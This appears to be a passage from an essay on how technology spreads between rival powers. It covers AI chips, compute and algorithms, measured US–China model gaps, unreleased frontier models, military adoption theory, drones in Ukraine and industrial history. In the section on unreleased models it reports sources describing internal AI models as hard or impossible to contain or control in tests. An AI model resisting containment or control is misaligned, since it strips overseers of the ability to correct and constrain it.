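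Stealing an AI model resembles the espionage in the stealth case, but the thief gains much more. Someone who steals a blueprint still has to build the aircraft, while someone who steals a model's parameters can use them right away on suitable hardware. The Gillis' doubts about espionage therefore apply much better to stolen research notes than to stolen models.

### Chips, money and secrecy

AI most resembles stealth aircraft in its hardware. A follower cannot copy an advanced chip by downloading a file, and making one requires machines and experience that very few companies have. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China. But CFR points out that producing Nvidia's chips depends on critical minerals whose supply China dominates, and that both governments use such chokepoints for leverage.

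A country short of chips can still train good models, but its developers have to economise. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports on a Bloomberg Intelligence study in which analysts say American developers rely on plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best possible performance, while Chinese developers take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. The analysts did not conclude which approach would do better.

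The United States has an even clearer lead in private investment. Private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, nearly twelve times the $9.3 billion invested in Chinese AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the American figure at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). But private investment understates China's strength, because the Chinese government has spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it power data centres.

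The companies also protect what they know. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

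Even a performance figure can help a rival. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Rivals learn from such figures what is possible, but not how to do it, much as they learned from OpenAI's earlier graph for o1 that longer reasoning was worth pursuing.

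### Better algorithms or more chips

How much this secrecy matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki by publishing the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent growth in capability but called compute an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

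The two statements are consistent if the final training run is counted separately from the work before it. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, and the compute for most of those trials is left out of the finished model's total. A follower that already knows which idea works can skip the failed trials.

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, suggest that a follower can match a rival's earlier model with a much smaller training run. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 about six months later. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index of overall capability, 147.4 for Grok 4 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. Epoch estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about one eighty-sixth as many.

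Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may not have used its compute well. A follower that trains on another model's outputs also benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. Still, an 86-fold difference is so large that even a big error would leave a substantial gap.

If AI capability came mainly from larger training runs, knowing the leader's methods would help a follower only a little. The follower's lag would depend on how fast it could buy or build chips, and governments could lengthen that lag by blocking sales. Algorithms are much easier to copy, because one engineer can explain them to another and export controls on hardware don't prevent this. If progress comes mainly from algorithms, the lag should therefore shrink once the leader's methods become known. But the leader also has more reason to keep those methods secret, and if the leader succeeds, a follower with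 plenty of chips can still fall behind.

Some algorithms are useful only to developers with a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A model design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A follower that copied this design would gain almost nothing if it could only do the smaller run, but would get the full benefit if it could do the larger one. Copying algorithms may thus keep China's leading companies close to America's while doing little for a university or a poorer country that wants to train its own models.

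Low training compute also makes the spread of AI harder to police. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal would let researchers publish algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. That assumption fails if better algorithms let smaller clusters produce dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, and that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

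McCandlish similarly said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家. By Epoch's estimate, Kimi K2.5 would fall below even the lower threshold.

### How far behind the followers are

Kapoor and Narayanan expected states to match frontier capabilities within months, and the measured gaps between released models are mostly consistent with that. Epoch AI estimates the gap in time and in points on its index. Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence express it as a percentage of performance, as does *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

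| Source of the figure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | Top American and Chinese models, April 2026 report | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | American and Chinese models, June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
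| China Daily | Top American and Chinese models, October 2026 | About 3% |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors, November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. Epoch's index combines results from many tests and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5.5 scored 158, so a model eight points behind would trail by 5 per cent. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the ranking and the gaps in points would be the same, but that model would trail by 14 per cent.

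Percentage gaps also shrink as tests become too easy. If the leader answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and the follower 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes. A "record-low" gap may mean the follower has caught up, or that the test no longer has enough hard questions.

Measuring the lag in time avoids both problems. The lag is the number of months between the leader first reaching a certain score and the follower matching it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so Moonshot was about five months behind.

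Epoch AI's two figures for how far open-weight models trail the frontier, four months and eight points, imply different lags. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an eight-point gap corresponds to almost seven months. The figures probably differ because a follower is closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, then falls further behind until its next release as the leader brings out new ones. On a randomly chosen day, the follower will usually be more than four months behind.

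The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, spans more than nine months of frontier progress. Some of that error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but differences of a month or two still mean little.

The choice of tests also matters. Moonshot published results on 35 tests for Kimi K3, its open-weight model. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind both, though that was still the best result any Chinese model had achieved.

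It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch study that put open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Open models have clearly gained since then, but the more recent figures conflict. Epoch estimated their lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence saw a sharp narrowing in June, while Ahmed warned in a November report that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A lag of four to nine months, with no clear trend, would fit nearly all of this evidence.

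If progress at the frontier has been speeding up, even a steady lag in months would mean a growing gap in capability. Scores on Epoch's index don't measure how large that gap is in practical terms.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons cover models that developers have released or described in public. Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more powerful unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. A mathematician at Anthropic has already used one of these unreleased models, a version of Claude that the company keeps for research, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

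Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model from November.

The effect on the measured lag is simple to work out. Suppose the leader keeps each model for some months before releasing it, and the follower does the same with its own. Then

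true lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the measured lag between released models is four months, but the leader holds its models for eight months before release and the follower for two, the follower is really ten months behind. On the earlier assumption that frontier capability quadruples every year, a four-month lag would make the leader 1.6 times as capable as the follower, and a ten-month lag 3.2 times. Somebody who could test only the released models couldn't tell which was the case.

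The eight-month figure is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real number. Developers have always held models back for a while to test them. Chinese developers must have unreleased models too, but those that publish their models to win users have less reason to wait, so comparing only released models probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

An unreleased model may also be less useful to its owner than one would expect from its scores. Mills's sources described the strongest internal models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in tests, and a company will hesitate to give important work to a model it cannot trust. But the company can use such a model for its own research without selling it to anyone, so the model could still give it a large advantage in developing the next one.

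Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would rule out open-weight releases and make distillation impossible, because rivals would have no access to the models' answers to train on. The company would also lose income, as Christiano pointed out about hoarding in general.

Companies have options between full release and none. Some people told Mills that companies could keep their most capable models internal and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model so that they could work on defences against cyberattacks. Arrangements like these bring in money or goodwill while revealing less to rivals than a full release would. They also give the developer power, because it chooses who gets the strongest capabilities.

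A rival would then learn what the leader has mainly through former staff and spies. Neither route requires the leader to release anything, and a rival that stole the parameters of an internal model would gain the leader's whole hidden lead at once.

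## Why armed forces with access to a technology fail to adopt it

An armed force that has invented, bought or stolen a technology may still be bad at using it. Between 1850 and 1880 the French navy had the first ironclad warship, the first mechanically powered submarine and the first warship with a steel hull, yet it never overtook the British. Larsen (2018) argues in *Power and Arms* that disagreements within the French navy kept it from working its inventions into a strategy. British shipyards also copied fast, and HMS Warrior, Britain's first ocean-going ironclad, was afloat about a year after the French Gloire, so those disagreements can't be the whole explanation.

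In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state needs enough money to buy or build the equipment for a new way of fighting, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

It covers new ways of fighting rather than single weapons. Blitzkrieg, the German method of attacking with tanks, aircraft and radios together, is an innovation in his sense, but the tank alone is not. He measures an innovation's spread from the point when somebody uses it in a way that makes its potential plain to everyone else, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other governments can then try to adopt it, counter it, ally with the first user or against it, or retreat into neutrality.

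Some armed forces choose not to adopt a technology even though they could. After Napoleon, Britain had the means to copy the French mass army. According to Larsen, its leaders thought they would rarely have to fight a large land war on the Continent, and they feared unrest at home if they recruited on that scale. They could also rely on allies.

### Money and organisation

Horowitz calls the first requirement financial intensity, meaning how much money a state has to find, relative to its military budget or its whole economy, and how quickly. He judges this by the price of each unit and by whether the underlying technology is civilian or purely military. Cheap equipment based on civilian technology rates low, expensive equipment based on purely military technology rates high, and the other two combinations rate medium.

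Unit price also affects how much an armed force can learn by experimenting. Larsen notes that rifles existed for some two hundred years before factories made them cheap enough to appear regularly on battlefields. A B-2 bomber costs between one and two billion dollars, so no air force can buy spare ones to experiment with.

The second requirement, organisational capital, is harder to pin down. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets", which roughly means whatever lets an organisation change its habits when war changes. He has three ways of measuring it, which Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* sets out:

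- How narrowly an armed force defines its job, judging by its internal documents. The US Marines define theirs more broadly than the US Army, so they should find it easier to take on a new way of doing it.
- How much of its budget goes on experiments.
- Its age, which he counts from the last change of regime or the last major war the country lost.

The third measure is based on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that old organisations stagnate. In an old army, each branch has a share of the budget to defend, and a defeat or a revolution can end these arrangements. The Yale reviewer objects that an organisation may have grown old because it adapts well. The measure is also hard to apply, because it depends on which defeats count as major. The American armed forces were five years old in 2026 if Afghanistan counts, and about fifty if only Vietnam does.

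Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first user had. The reviewer thinks this risks circular reasoning, because when a concept is this vague, it is tempting to take the fact that a state adopted an innovation as proof that it had the capacity to.

Combining the two requirements gives four predictions, which Larsen reproduces from the book:

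| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Speed of spread | Likely winners | Horowitz's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Nobody for long | Chemical weapons |
| High | Low | Medium | Existing great powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Smaller or newer powers that adapt easily | Napoleonic warfare, blitzkrieg |
| High | High | Slow | The few that manage both, for a long time | Aircraft carriers |

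Expensive innovations favour existing great powers because they have the largest budgets and can often use the new equipment in their existing operations. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), Horowitz said that such innovations "tend to help the rich get richer".

Organisational change is hard for a leading power because it has to give up habits that helped it become one. Its senior officers made their careers in the old way of fighting, and its training and promotion rules also suit that way. Extra money doesn't change this quickly and may be spent on the old way of fighting.

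Horowitz's favourite example is Germany's victory over France in 1940. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. The Allies had more tanks, 3,079 to Germany's 2,439, according to figures Larsen takes from the historian Ernest May. The Germans had worked out how to use all this equipment together, and they defeated France in six weeks.

The last row of the table counts against the idea that slow spread keeps power divided. By Horowitz's reasoning, the innovations that spread most slowly give the first successful user the longest advantage, so they can replace the old leader with a new one.

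### Aircraft carriers

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) retells how the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The British navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so its officers at first wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to see the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

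According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, the three navies had similar opportunities in aviation between the wars, but the British faltered in adapting their command structure and doctrine. Better technology therefore doesn't explain the difference. For most of that period the Royal Air Force controlled the British navy's aircraft, which probably made adapting harder. The Americans experimented at sea. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier Saratoga left the battle fleet and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal. Even so, *War on the Waves* describes American carrier aviation as fragile at first and its doctrine as uncertain, and credits combat in the Second World War with making it the centre of American sea power.

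The British understood the potential of carrier aircraft better than this account suggests. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from HMS Illustrious put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. But Japan used six carriers and about 350 aircraft to attack Pearl Harbor a year later, and Britain could not have mounted an attack on that scale.

After 1945, aircraft carriers spread much further than the ability to fight with them. Britain sold or lent small wartime carriers to several navies, and one of them ended up in Argentina as the Veinticinco de Mayo. During the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentine navy planned to strike the British fleet from it, but the wind was too light to launch loaded bombers. Then a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano, and the carrier returned to port for the rest of the war.

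The Soviet Union had far more money than Argentina and still failed to master carrier warfare after decades of trying. Horowitz attributes this to the difficulty of systems integration, which also makes stealth fighters hard to copy. A navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate all this with its other ships and submarines. Russia inherited one large carrier, the Admiral Kuznetsov, which lost two fighters in about three weeks off Syria in 2016, both because of problems with the cables that stop landing aircraft.

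The number of countries that have adopted carrier warfare depends on how strictly adoption is defined. According to a review in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz's standard is so strict that a navy seems to need a supercarrier with its own frigates and submarine, which only the United States has. The reviewer would prefer to measure adoption on a scale rather than as a yes or no, and thinks France deserves some credit because its carrier, the Charles de Gaulle, also launches jets by catapult.

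The Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* includes an older list of seven countries that flew fixed-wing aircraft from ships: Brazil, China, France, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United States. The list leaves out India, which has had carriers since 1961. Brazil has since given up its carrier, and Britain, which had none in service at the time, has built two. So more than a century after the first carrier, between one and about eight countries have adopted the technology.

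Most countries without aircraft carriers never tried to acquire them. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes Horowitz's finding that most countries strongly prefer to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. These cost much less and can remove much of a carrier's advantage near a country's own coast. A country without carriers may therefore be weaker than the United States in the middle of the Pacific but still quite hard to attack.

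China's experience with aircraft carriers suggests that the organisational barrier delays a rich and determined follower rather than shutting it out. Its navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades by 2018, when Horowitz thought it was only starting to build real competence. In June 2025 two of its carriers exercised in the western Pacific at the same time, and by the end of that year it had three in service. But the delay has been very long, and China has yet to use a carrier in combat, which the Americans first did in 1942.

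### Battle fleets

Navies found it easier to adopt battleships like the Dreadnought of 1906, which German yards matched within three years. Gunnery officers had to learn the mathematics of shell trajectories instead of how to climb rigging, and crews had to look after engines instead of sails. But a fleet still fought with heavy guns on large ships. Horowitz rates the innovation as medium in both the money and the organisational change it required.

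According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's account of the book, the Dreadnought made fewer German battleships obsolete than British ones, so Germany gained on Britain after an initial period of inferiority. But Britain could afford to keep building, and it still had a clear lead in modern battleships when war came in 1914. This fits the idea that expensive innovations suit the powers already ahead, provided they don't have to reorganise too much.

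The British navy was much worse at adopting torpedo boats and submarines, although each cost far less than a battleship. They threatened its expertise in winning gun battles between large ships. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the Dreadnought through, also wanted flotillas of small craft to defend Britain's coasts. Larsen attributes his failure partly to how much the navy would have had to change, though historians disagree about how far Fisher meant to go. The comparison is still useful because the navy had the same budget and enemies in both cases, yet adopted the costly innovation more readily than the disruptive one.

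### Unable or unwilling?

Horowitz had only a handful of cases to study for carriers, so for a statistical test he turned to terrorist groups, which also have budgets, hierarchies and established ways of working. His *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) treats suicide bombing as an innovation that is cheap but requires a lot of organisational change, because a group has to recruit and train people differently. Older groups should therefore find it harder to adopt. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, and the Palestine Liberation Organization took about two decades to do so. Al-Qaeda had no established way of operating to change, and it sent members to learn from Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on American embassies.

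Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed this case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory once the problems in the research design are corrected. Their main criticism was of how Horowitz measured a group's age, which he did by subtracting its founding year from 2006. A group that started in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counts as 23 years old, while one that started in 2005 counts as one year old, although neither had time to develop fixed habits.

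Gilli and Gilli point out in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) that of the 41 groups in the data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The founders of those groups may have wanted to use the tactic from the start. In that case, the link between a group's youth and its adoption of the tactic would have nothing to do with flexibility.

The Gillis also objected that Horowitz counted every group that didn't adopt the tactic as unable to adopt it. They added a rough measure of how much each group stood to gain from the tactic, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army it was fighting. With this measure included, a group's age was no longer a statistically significant predictor of adoption in seven of nine versions of the analysis.

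Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as bases and police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to a group's incentives. He added that his prediction had always been about whether a group formed before or after the tactic appeared in the early 1980s. The Gillis answered that this measures the period a group lived through, not how rigid it was. Horowitz has a point about the vehicles, but his own measure is unconvincing even if they are left out of the argument. The Gillis don't reject his wider idea, and they think organisational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare.

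The objection that non-adopters may be unwilling rather than unable also applies to states. Most navies without carriers never wanted any. North Korea got nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, and the Yale reviewer thinks a state that wants an innovation badly enough may usually get it. Horowitz's best evidence is therefore the countries that tried hard and failed, as the Soviet Union did with carriers, because lack of interest can't explain their failure.

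### How armed forces took up electricity

AI doesn't fit this theory neatly. Horowitz designed the theory for mature innovations with a clear first use. In his 2018 article, he compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which improve many weapons but aren't weapons themselves.

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe use electricity as their main case to argue that technologies of this kind affect armed forces broadly, after a long delay, and often indirectly, through the rest of the economy. Such technologies therefore favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

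Armies and navies used electricity for telegraphs, searchlights, mines, gun turrets, submarine motors and radio, so no single weapon can represent its effect on war. That effect also took decades to develop. HMS Inflexible had electric lighting in 1881, but the first British warship with radar went to sea only in 1938. In between, engineers had to invent new devices, manufacturers had to learn to make them in quantity, and crews had to learn to trust them.

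Ding and Dafoe contrast Britain with Russia to show why civilian industry matters. Russia had inventors and military interest in radio. Alexander Popov, who taught at a naval school near St Petersburg, demonstrated a radio receiver in 1895. But Russia's electrical industry was small and relied heavily on German companies, and the fleet it sent against Japan in 1904 carried German radios. In August 1914, Russia's armies in East Prussia were short of telephone cable and trained code clerks. Their commanders sent unencoded orders by radio, and the Germans listened in before the battle of Tannenberg.

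Britain had Marconi's radio business and the companies that laid most of the world's undersea telegraph cables. During the First World War, its navy used a chain of radio stations to locate German ships. Britain was richer than Russia in almost every way, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the electrical industry. The comparison still suggests why an early military lead in a general technology may not last. Russia could buy radios, but it couldn't quickly buy the technicians, spare parts and experience that a large civilian industry produces.

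If AI works like this, a delay of decades would give followers time, but only those with a strong AI industry could make much use of it. The rest would buy from others, as the Russian navy did.

### What Horowitz expected from AI

In 2018, Horowitz described two possible futures. In one, the most useful military AI is close to what companies build for civilian customers. It spreads quickly because companies everywhere have reasons to copy it and governments can turn to their own firms. Training a system takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes much less, so a finished system can spread as software. Being first brings little lasting advantage, and many countries compete, as they did over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century.

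He also expected the number of weapons to matter more in that future. Since the Second World War, rich armed forces have bought fewer but better weapons. If everyone has AI of similar quality, armed forces may compete on quantity again, using large swarms of cheap machines to threaten expensive ships and aircraft.

In the other future, the most important AI has no civilian equivalent. His main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Military systems also have to withstand jamming, hacking and deception, which matter less in civilian uses such as photo tagging. Rivals would then struggle to copy the leader, and competition would stay among today's strongest powers, especially the United States, China and Russia.

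Horowitz thought the leading power ran the greatest risk in this second case, because it tends to believe it is ahead until its lack of imagination matters. He already saw warning signs in Washington. The US Navy had tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Instead of developing it into an armed aircraft, the navy chose the MQ-25, an unarmed drone that refuels crewed fighters. Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone footage, went more smoothly, in his view because it threatened nobody's status.

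The article covers only narrow AI, systems built for one task. Horowitz thought no country was likely to get far enough ahead in general AI to secure its position before others caught up, but he did not examine the question closely. Today's models do many kinds of work, so a country that keeps the best ones to itself could have an advantage that he did not include in either of his two futures.

He argued more clearly that the technology spreads fast in *Battles of Precise Mass*, a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs. The war in Ukraine had convinced him that cheap electronics and software let many states, and even armed groups, attack both accurately and in large numbers.

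### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine fits much of the first forecast. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, many of them small craft that cost a few hundred dollars and are steered through an onboard camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that such tactical drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to and losses of Russian equipment.

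Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept an advantage for long. When jamming cut the radio link between pilots and drones, Russia began to fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, and Ukraine followed within months. Russia also set up a specialist unit, Rubicon, to hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. Both armies could learn, and by copying quickly, each helped keep the other from breaking through.

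Armed forces that have drones do not necessarily fight well with them. Watling and Reynolds found that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the crew. Since this means 20 to 40 per cent got through, the same stock of drones can do twice as much damage with a more skilled crew or on a different part of the front, without any improvement to the drone itself.

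In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several air bases, some thousands of kilometres from the front. The drones were cheap and other countries could easily have bought similar ones, but the planning took Ukraine about a year and a half.

Ukraine also changed its organisation. In 2024 it made its unmanned forces a separate branch of the military, and it later let units exchange points from confirmed hits for new equipment. Horowitz would expect these changes to help. But Ukraine was short of artillery shells and fighting for its survival, so the case also supports the Gillis, who think incentives explain much of what others attribute to flexibility.

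The war is limited evidence about AI because people steer most of the drones, and the software often takes over only for the last stretch, if at all. Both sides also depend on China for motors, batteries and other parts. Many countries can now field such weapons, but China could hurt most of them by refusing to sell the parts, so drones have spread much more widely than control over their production.

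### The American and Chinese armed forces

The Pentagon has adopted AI fastest where it could do so without reorganising much. In December 2025 it opened a website called GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. The number with access does not show how many of them do their jobs differently as a result.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to choose artillery targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reported that about 20 people using it could do targeting work that took a staff of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The corps had spent years on repeated exercises in which soldiers and software engineers changed the system together, so an army that only bought the software shouldn't expect the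 same result.

Large numbers of autonomous weapons have proved harder to field. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of them within two years. By then it had delivered hundreds. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring the scattered drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo set a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than three years after Ukraine created its own drone branch.

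That is slow, though the United States has been under less pressure than Ukraine. The new command's effect may depend on whether it helps drone specialists get promoted. Horowitz cites Stephen Rosen's finding that armed forces adopt innovations when they promote officers with the new skills. For example, in 1926 Congress reserved the command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation, which gave ambitious young officers a reason to learn to fly. If drone specialists can't reach the top ranks, the command may end up serving the pilots and ship captains who already run the services.

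China's armed forces have problems of their own. Sam Bresnick, also at the Georgetown centre, read 59 articles by Chinese defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that they worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing, and whether commanders could trust the systems. For about a decade, Chinese military publications have also carried complaints about the "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or cope with surprises.

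China's leadership also keeps changing the structure and senior command of the armed forces. It created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and information warfare in 2015 and dissolved it in 2024. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers from the Communist Party, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. China last fought a major war in 1979, so few serving officers have experience of one.

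We don't know how much these difficulties hold back Chinese AI. The articles Bresnick read date from 2016 to 2022, before the recent rapid progress in AI, and experts who want a bigger budget have reason to emphasize shortcomings. Weak officers could even make AI more attractive, because software that suggests decisions might make up for some of their weaknesses. Horowitz similarly expected autocracies to like systems that reduce their reliance on people they don't trust. But an officer who can't judge a situation may not notice when the software's suggestion is wrong.

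Both countries nominally have the technology, but both struggle with the reorganisation it requires. A government can count its rival's aircraft carriers by satellite, but it has no comparable way to see how well the rival's commanders use AI. Horowitz expects each side to assume the worst and rush to adopt AI, which could lead armed forces to rely on systems before they have learned how to fight with them.

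## How slow adoption of steam, electricity and computers changed the leading power

Writing about military electricity, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued roughly that an army can be slow to learn and still win if the economy behind it is strong enough. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding examines how technological revolutions change which economy leads the world. He thinks the gap between countries opens while the technology is spreading, so a slow spread would not necessarily keep rivals level.

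Several countries may learn of an invention at about the same time, but it takes decades to spread through their economies, and some countries adopt it in far more industries than others do. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) uses this slow, uneven spread to explain why some industrial leaders pull away from the rest. He limits the theory to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and are useful in most sectors.

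Earlier writers paid more attention to inventors and new industries. According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in one or two fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits until others learn to compete. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, as quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), summarised the usual view as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." The two theories differ on three points:

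| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later, once many industries have adapted |
| What gives a country its advantage | Inventing first and keeping others out | Spreading the technology through its own economy |
| Where growth happens | In one or two new industries | Across most of the economy |

A gap can open between two countries that start level and have the same technology if one adopts it faster. Suppose the technology raises output by 60 per cent once every industry uses it, and one country steadily reaches that point in 40 years and the other in 60. After 40 years the faster country produces 14 per cent more from the same resources, and the slower one catches up over the next 20. If everything happened ten times as fast, the gap would be just as large but would last six years instead of sixty. In this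 example, a slower spread gives the leader much longer to use its advantage but doesn't make the advantage larger. If the slower country never gets the technology into all its industries, the gap never closes.

Ding measures leadership by productivity. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from the Brussels research institute ECIPE, he said he would choose productivity if he could pick only one variable behind the rise and fall of nations. He relies on historians such as Paul Kennedy for the argument that economic leaders then turn their wealth into military and political influence.

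### Britain, 1780–1840

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and cotton spinners were taking up the spinning jenny and the water frame at about the same time. But Britain's industrial output and total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) did not rise dramatically until decades later. Ding takes this delay as evidence against leading-sector theory, because cotton was booming well before the economy as a whole became much more productive.

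He gives most of the credit to iron machinery and the factory system, which spread through many trades. The steam engine probably spread too late to have contributed much. Most cotton mills still ran on water power in 1800, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and made its largest contribution after 1850, when high-pressure engines had become common.

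Britain's rivals could have used iron machinery too, but they used less of it. Ding thinks Britain's advantage was its large number of ordinary mechanics and engineers who understood applied mechanics. Many of them learned it at evening lectures and in mechanics' institutes, which were colleges for working men. France had outstanding scientists, but fewer people who could install a machine in a provincial workshop and keep it running. Another popular explanation is that Britain had cheap coal, but Ding told ECIPE in an interview that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time such machinery came into wide use.

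War is a serious rival explanation for Britain's lead. Between 1793 and 1815, France and the Netherlands suffered blockade, conscription and, in the Dutch case, annexation, while no foreign army occupied Britain. It's hard to say how much of that lead Britain would have had without the wars.

Whatever the causes, Britain's industrial lead became large. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch's rough estimates, Britain and France each made a little over 4 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1800. By 1860 Britain made about 20 per cent and France about 8. Machinery had spread slowly enough for anyone to study it, yet Britain still ended up with two and a half times France's manufacturing output. Europe nevertheless had five great powers after 1815, so its political order was multipolar even though Britain was the single industrial leader.

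### The United States and Germany, 1870–1914

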